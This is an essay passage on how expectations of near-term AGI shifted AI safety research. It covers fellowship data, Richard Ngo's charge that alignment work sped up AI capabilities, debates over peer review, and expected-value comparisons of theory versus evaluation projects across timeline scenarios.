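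In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected the projects and mentors publicly listed by MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, four fellowships in which people try out AI safety research. Garg had been applying for such positions and came to see each project as a senior researcher's bet on what will matter. Garg labelled every entry with its research themes to see which themes the field is betting on as it trains its next researchers.

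Lists like these are a poor guide to how established researchers changed direction. A mentor may offer beginners an experiment because it fits into a few months, and keep slower work for themselves. A theorist who left for a policy job wouldn't appear. A project can also have several themes, so the size of each theme depends on how the analyst counts overlaps.

Career records would be better evidence. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* introduces a dataset of more than 600 former fellows, with over 200 profiles from MATS but only 11 from the policy institute IAPS. It lists several questions that researchers could still answer with the data, including how many fellows remain in AI safety after one, two or three years and which fellowships send the most people to particular companies.

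A longer history, *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, covers 323 events, 129 actors and 18 research directions between 2005 and June 2026. It finds that money and research attention rarely move together, and that one tends to follow the other by years. For example, if funding for evaluation came after the research began, it can't explain why the first researchers moved into evaluation, though it might explain why others followed. But a count of events doesn't show how many people worked on each direction.

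The field's growth makes any change in its make-up harder to interpret. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, an analysis of publications, finds that AI safety research is growing fast but is still a tiny part of all AI research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reported in December 2025 that applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years. If 20 of a field's 100 researchers work on theory and 300 newcomers all choose experiments, the share working on theory falls from 20% to 5% even though nobody has stopped working on theory.

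Even with a perfect count of the moves, someone would have to estimate what the researchers would have discovered in their old jobs to know what research was lost.

### Ngo's charge that alignment research sped up AI

Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, thinks practical alignment work had a much worse effect than the neglect of theory. In *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), he argues that alignment researchers played a major part in making AI more capable. He blames "pragmatic alignment", a culture in which people justified almost any work at an AI company by its expected effect on safety, and hardly anyone challenged them when the argument was weak. The term is broader than the pragmatic interpretability of DeepMind's team. Ngo includes himself in this criticism. He once downvoted a post on the subject, probably because he was afraid that alignment researchers would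 alienate OpenAI.

Much of Ngo's evidence from OpenAI concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike had each proposed a way for people to supervise AI more capable than themselves, and they justified this training method as a first step toward this. Ngo thinks the next step mostly never happened. The method did make language models much more useful. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way, to answers from a model over 100 times larger that had learned only from example answers.

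Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, led the work to build larger language models, partly because he wanted one strong enough to discuss human values with people. Ngo says Irving supported this strategy and Christiano opposed it. Some alignment researchers joined another OpenAI project, WebGPT, because they thought letting a model look things up online would make models more honest. Much of WebGPT's code then went into ChatGPT, which a former WebGPT team member described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

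Something similar happened at the other two companies. Irving moved to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model, Gopher, in 2020. He then led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later said a real chatbot had needed this training. In its first paper, Anthropic described training a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly. Ngo objects that no such assistant existed yet, so Anthropic's researchers had to build one before they could align it.

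Nearly all of this happened before ChatGPT came out, so it wasn't a cost of the changes that followed. It may help explain them, because alignment researchers had helped build the systems that shortened other people's timelines. Some of these researchers had believed for years that AGI was coming soon. Ngo remembers Leike arguing in a 2019 talk at DeepMind that AGI was about six years away, when almost nobody else there agreed.

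Ngo's evidence shows that alignment researchers did this work and that companies used it, but not how much later the same products would have appeared without those researchers. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good example conversations. Ngo considers the InstructGPT result strong evidence against this. Beth Barnes pointed out to him that the result probably overstates the benefit of the training, because the training had optimised the model for the raters' preferences. Ngo found this plausible but didn't think it changed his point much.

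He also attacks one of the main arguments for tolerating faster progress. An "overhang" exists when AI could improve quickly because people haven't yet used some available resource. Christiano argued that using it up early makes later progress slower and less abrupt. For example, he would rather have the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because companies would then have less room to increase their spending suddenly.

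This argument works only if something else limits progress later. Ngo complains that alignment researchers have found reasons to speed up algorithmic progress, investment and public understanding, each time assuming that the limit lay elsewhere. He adds that many of them, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility that AI could improve itself extremely fast through better software alone. If so, a shortage of chips wouldn't slow it down as the argument requires.

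His objection matters for Christiano's 2023 defence of publishing test results. In that defence, the harm from speeding up AI cancels out only if each day of acceleration slows later progress by half a day, so a day of later slowdown offsets two days of acceleration. If the later slowdown is only a tenth of a day, the net harm equals 0.8 days of acceleration. Christiano would then have to rely entirely on the other benefits of informing companies and governments.

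Ngo isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he doesn't think he can reliably predict consequences on that scale, but he is sure that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intend should not have great power. He also thinks that "alignment research" no longer has a clear meaning. Companies have used the term for making assistants more useful and for restricting what the assistants say about politics, and now use it for automating research, which could also speed up AI development. He has stopped trying to rescue the term, though he still considers the alignment problem real and extremely important.

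### Replies to Ngo

Sam, who leads Anthropic's team on supervising AI whose work people can't easily judge, gave the most detailed reply to Ngo. He said he would have made the same choices as Christiano, so if those choices had made things worse, he should change what he did. But he wanted the harm properly weighed against the benefits. Many of the faults that make an AI product annoying are alignment faults, so he expected almost any progress on alignment to make AI more valuable to companies. He didn't think this added value could by itself show that the work was a mistake.

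Sam thought the situation could easily have been worse. Today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. They write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, and they are somewhat useful for tasks a computer can't score. He thought building AI from language models probably explained a lot of this. He also defended starting with human feedback, because researchers who skip the simple method can't tell whether a more complicated one adds anything. He agreed that the arguments about overhangs looked bad in hindsight.

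Ngo replied that many things had gone better than expected, but mostly through luck. Neither of them could settle how much of the improvement was due to alignment researchers. Sam conceded that he was publishing less than before, partly because some of his work involved Anthropic's private training methods or made its models more valuable. This supports Ngo, because research that only one company can use does less to make AI in general safer.

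A researcher from the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague doubted that it was practical to follow Ngo's standards. In early 2023 the group had discussed giving language models space to work through a problem, and using software that lets them act as agents. It considered these obvious ways to make AI more capable, so it wrote nothing about them and continued its theoretical work. It got almost no credit for this, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money until its funding improved in 2026. Ngo answered that a smaller community that gave credit for such restraint would achieve more in the long run.

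His complaint about the companies wasn't new. The specialists in *Big Picture AI Safety* commonly named support for the leading AGI companies as a mistake, but there was no consensus, and others named advocating an unhelpful pause.

Ngo wants at least a few researchers to become independent enough of the field's money and friendships to think clearly about what went wrong. He suspects that for many of them the first step is to "panic less about short timelines". He also recommends choosing as if many other people will make the same choice, so someone tempted to join a company to reduce its harm should ask what happens if everyone with that excuse joins. He wants people to state publicly which beliefs a decision depends on, and to admit when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. If researchers had done this since 2022, it would be much easier to tell which of them redirected their work because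 of timelines.

Ngo's advice about panic is sensible whenever AGI arrives, but it isn't evidence about when that will be. He had published it by late August, more than two months before METR's assessment of Anthropic. A researcher can take his warning about self-deception seriously and still calmly conclude that AGI is probably two years away.

### Avoiding peer review and universities

Short timelines also affect how researchers publish. Jacob Hilton, then running ARC, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might feel they have no time to stand around writing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Many researchers post their results online instead, often on the forum LessWrong.

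Short timelines only partly explain why AI safety researchers outside universities avoid the normal academic venues. In 2023 David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons they usually gave him. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. The first two reasons would still apply if AGI were 50 years away. Peer review in computer science has also become worse, as overworked reviewers hand papers to ChatGPT, and machine-learning researchers of all kinds now post their work before anyone reviews it.

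One drawback is that researchers repeat old work. Specialists in language processing complained to the publication Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability "reinvent" existing methods. DeepMind's interpretability team eventually compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes on its own, but an outside reviewer might have asked for that comparison sooner.

Another drawback is groupthink. Transformer quotes a research team that compared studies of scheming AI with attempts about 50 years ago to teach apes language, in which researchers read too much into what they saw. The team takes scheming seriously, but points out that most of the papers come from a small, close-knit group of people who already expect AGI soon. Some specialists interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* also thought the field was too insular.

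Informal review can work well, as it did when two researchers who already worked on similar theory found the flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 proof. But reviewers from the same small field, though good at finding an invalid step, are less likely to ask whether the whole problem is worth solving.

Moving to a company can subject researchers' work to a different kind of review. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. Some researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish.

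The loss of public trust may matter most to people who moved into policy because they expected AGI soon. They have to persuade officials who can't judge the research themselves and who rely partly on peer review and academic posts to decide whom to believe. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much AI safety research, so Transformer has its own tie to the field it criticises.

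### A worked illustration

Whether these costs were worth paying depends partly on how much slow work a short timeline rules out. The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show how the comparison works. A theory project is worth 10 if AGI takes more than ten years to arrive, and an evaluation project is worth 2 if AGI takes more than one year. Otherwise each is worth nothing. Assume that AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year that begins without it. If the median wait is *m* years, the chance that AGI takes longer than *t* years is

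$$P(T>t)=2^{-t/m}$$

With a median of 40 years, theory is worth 10 × 2<sup>−10/40</sup>, or 8.4, and evaluation is worth 2.0. The other rows follow in the same way:

| Forecast | Theory | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 40 years | 8.4 | 2.0 |
| Median of 9 years | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Median of 3 years | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Median of 3 years, and AI recovers a tenth of theory's value from unfinished work | 1.9 | 1.6 |

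The last row allows for Vladimir Nesov's argument that people can hand unfinished theory to AI. There is a 90% chance that AGI arrives before the theory is finished, and in that case the unfinished work is worth 1 instead of nothing. This adds 0.9 to the expected value of theory, which puts it ahead again. The two projects would be equal if AI recovered only about 7% of the theory's value.

Theory stays ahead of evaluation until the median falls below about 3.9 years. With these values, the nine-year median that MIRI's researchers gave in autumn 2023 would not have been a reason to leave theory. MIRI's leaders had another reason, since they doubted that the research would work at all. The table assumes that both projects succeed. If theory had less than a 40% chance of success and evaluation were certain to succeed, evaluation would be ahead at nine years too.

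The result also depends on the shape of the forecast. The forecast used here has a median of three years but still gives a 10% chance that AGI takes more than ten, and that chance accounts for all of the 1.0 in the third row. If a researcher is instead sure that AGI will arrive in two to five years, theory has no chance of being finished in time and is worth only 1 even with the handoff, while evaluation is worth its full 2. Two people with the same median could therefore reasonably choose different projects.

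The same formula applies to peer review. If a finding is useful only before AGI, waiting three months for a conference reduces its expected value by about 6% when the median time to AGI is three years, and by 16% when it is one year. That loss is easily justified if the review stops a team from spending another year on the wrong method, but not if it makes the finding only slightly more reliable. Researchers who post a paper at once and submit it for review afterwards lose only the time it takes to write it properly.

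### Whether effort counts for more if AGI comes soon

Some people give short timelines more weight than their probability alone justifies. They argue that if AGI comes soon, the danger is greater and fewer people will have worked on reducing it, so each person's effort counts for more. Forethought calls this "leverage" and compares it across three scenarios, in which AI fully automates its own research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

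Forethought accepts that greater danger and neglect favour working on the 2027 scenario. But preventing an AI takeover is valuable only if people then make something good of the future, and the chance of that also depends on the date. If a project lowers the risk of takeover by *Δp*, and the future is worth *V* on average when no takeover happens, the project is worth

$$\text{impact}=\Delta p\times V$$

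Two of Forethought's researchers, Mia and Will, each estimated *V* by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability assumes that there has been no AI takeover and that the conditions in the rows above it have been met. Mia's estimate comes first in each pair:

| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of under 20 people controls nearly everything | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
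| No other global catastrophe | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good enough values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| People reflect well and different value systems can cooperate | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| Value of the future, *V* | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

Mia's estimates of the future's value are several times Will's, mainly because they disagree about how many people have good enough values. This gap matters less than it seems because the comparison uses only the ratios between dates. Mia estimates that the future is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario, and Will estimates 54% more. A researcher who could lower the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to lower it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good.

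Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would manage this, so it thinks they should concentrate on short timelines. It recommends that funders plan for a date close to 2035, because organisations that can use large sums well take years to build. Effective altruism has grown by about 10 to 25% a year, and at that rate its resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035. Forethought tentatively recommends planning for about 2045 to people who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover.

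The researchers acknowledge that these estimates are fragile. They first expected the future to look best on long timelines, but changed their minds largely because they think China is more likely to lead in AI if timelines are long, and that a Chinese lead would make extreme concentration of power more likely. Someone who disagrees about China would get different results. The researchers also thought 2027 might have come out best if they had made the estimates on another day. Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, but correcting this small error doesn't change the order.

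Their more lasting point is that the decision depends on the probability of each scenario as well as on leverage. Suppose the only possible dates are 2027 and 2035. Someone who gives 2027 a 30% chance should work on it only if they can lower the risk by 3.0 to 3.6 times as much as they could in 2035. At a 60% chance, the range falls to 0.9 to 1.0, so they don't need to be able to lower the risk more in 2027 than in 2035. A person who found the November 2026 forecasts convincing could therefore concentrate on short timelines without believing that their work would lower the risk more there.

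A commenter on *Broad Timelines* gives another reason to prefer short-timeline work: it usually remains useful if AGI comes later, whereas long-timeline work is less useful if AGI comes soon. This is probably true of many evaluations and monitoring tools, but it leaves out what is lost when slow research stops. If a theory group breaks up and AGI then takes 15 years, its members can start again, but they can't recover the years they missed. Forethought makes the related point that people can't always postpone long-timeline work without losing something.

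### Reasonable choices and good outcomes

A choice can be reasonable on the evidence available and still turn out badly. In the illustration, a researcher with a three-year median and no hope of a handoff should choose evaluation. If AGI then takes 12 years, theory would have been worth five times as much, but the choice was still right when the researcher made it. If MIRI's former theorists eventually solve a central problem, that alone won't show that MIRI was unreasonable to part with them.

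Ngo says that Leike and Amodei expected AGI to have arrived by now. They were wrong about the date, but right that AI would progress faster than almost anyone thought. Being right about the general direction doesn't show that their specific forecasts were well founded, or that building larger models was good for safety.

We can judge whether a choice was reasonable by asking what the person knew, which alternatives they considered and how much they would lose if they were wrong. Judging the outcome also requires comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened, and we usually have to guess the latter.

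Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, and that decision looks good so far. The team based it on its own experiments, so it did not depend on an accurate forecast, and the team could still return to the research later. When the team changed its whole programme, it said it would choose problems that its members were better placed than others to solve.

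It is less certain how well DeepMind's shift away from autoencoders turned out. Anthropic later moved in a similar direction, which suggests that there was other useful work to do. But if Nick Cammarata is right that most neurons are readable without autoencoders, DeepMind's team may have given up too early on explaining whole networks, even though it was justified in doing less work on autoencoders.

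The decision to join OpenAI's Superalignment team in July 2023 is more doubtful. The team's aim was reasonable as one of several approaches. If AI could do alignment research within a few years, some people needed to find out how to trust it, and the company with the best model was an obvious place to try. OpenAI had also publicly promised the team a large share of its computing power.

But people could see at the time that the promise had no public schedule and that nobody outside the company could enforce it. It was harder to judge how far to trust the company's leaders. Ngo, who was working at OpenAI, remembers Sam Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress towards AGI would help safety by reducing a possible overhang in computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power and so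 undermine that argument. He says he had avoided considering that Altman might not mean what he said. New recruits would have found it at least as hard to tell. It is reasonable to criticise them for accepting a vague promise, but not for not knowing about plans that became known later.

OpenAI closed the team long before its first milestone, so it fell well short of its own goals. The idea of automating alignment research survived, and Ngo expects that Leike has played a significant part in Anthropic's push to do it. The benefit of that push depends on whether automation helps alignment more than it speeds up AI. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that automation is already speeding up AI substantially. Nobody has a comparable estimate for alignment, partly because researchers don't agree on how to measure its progress.
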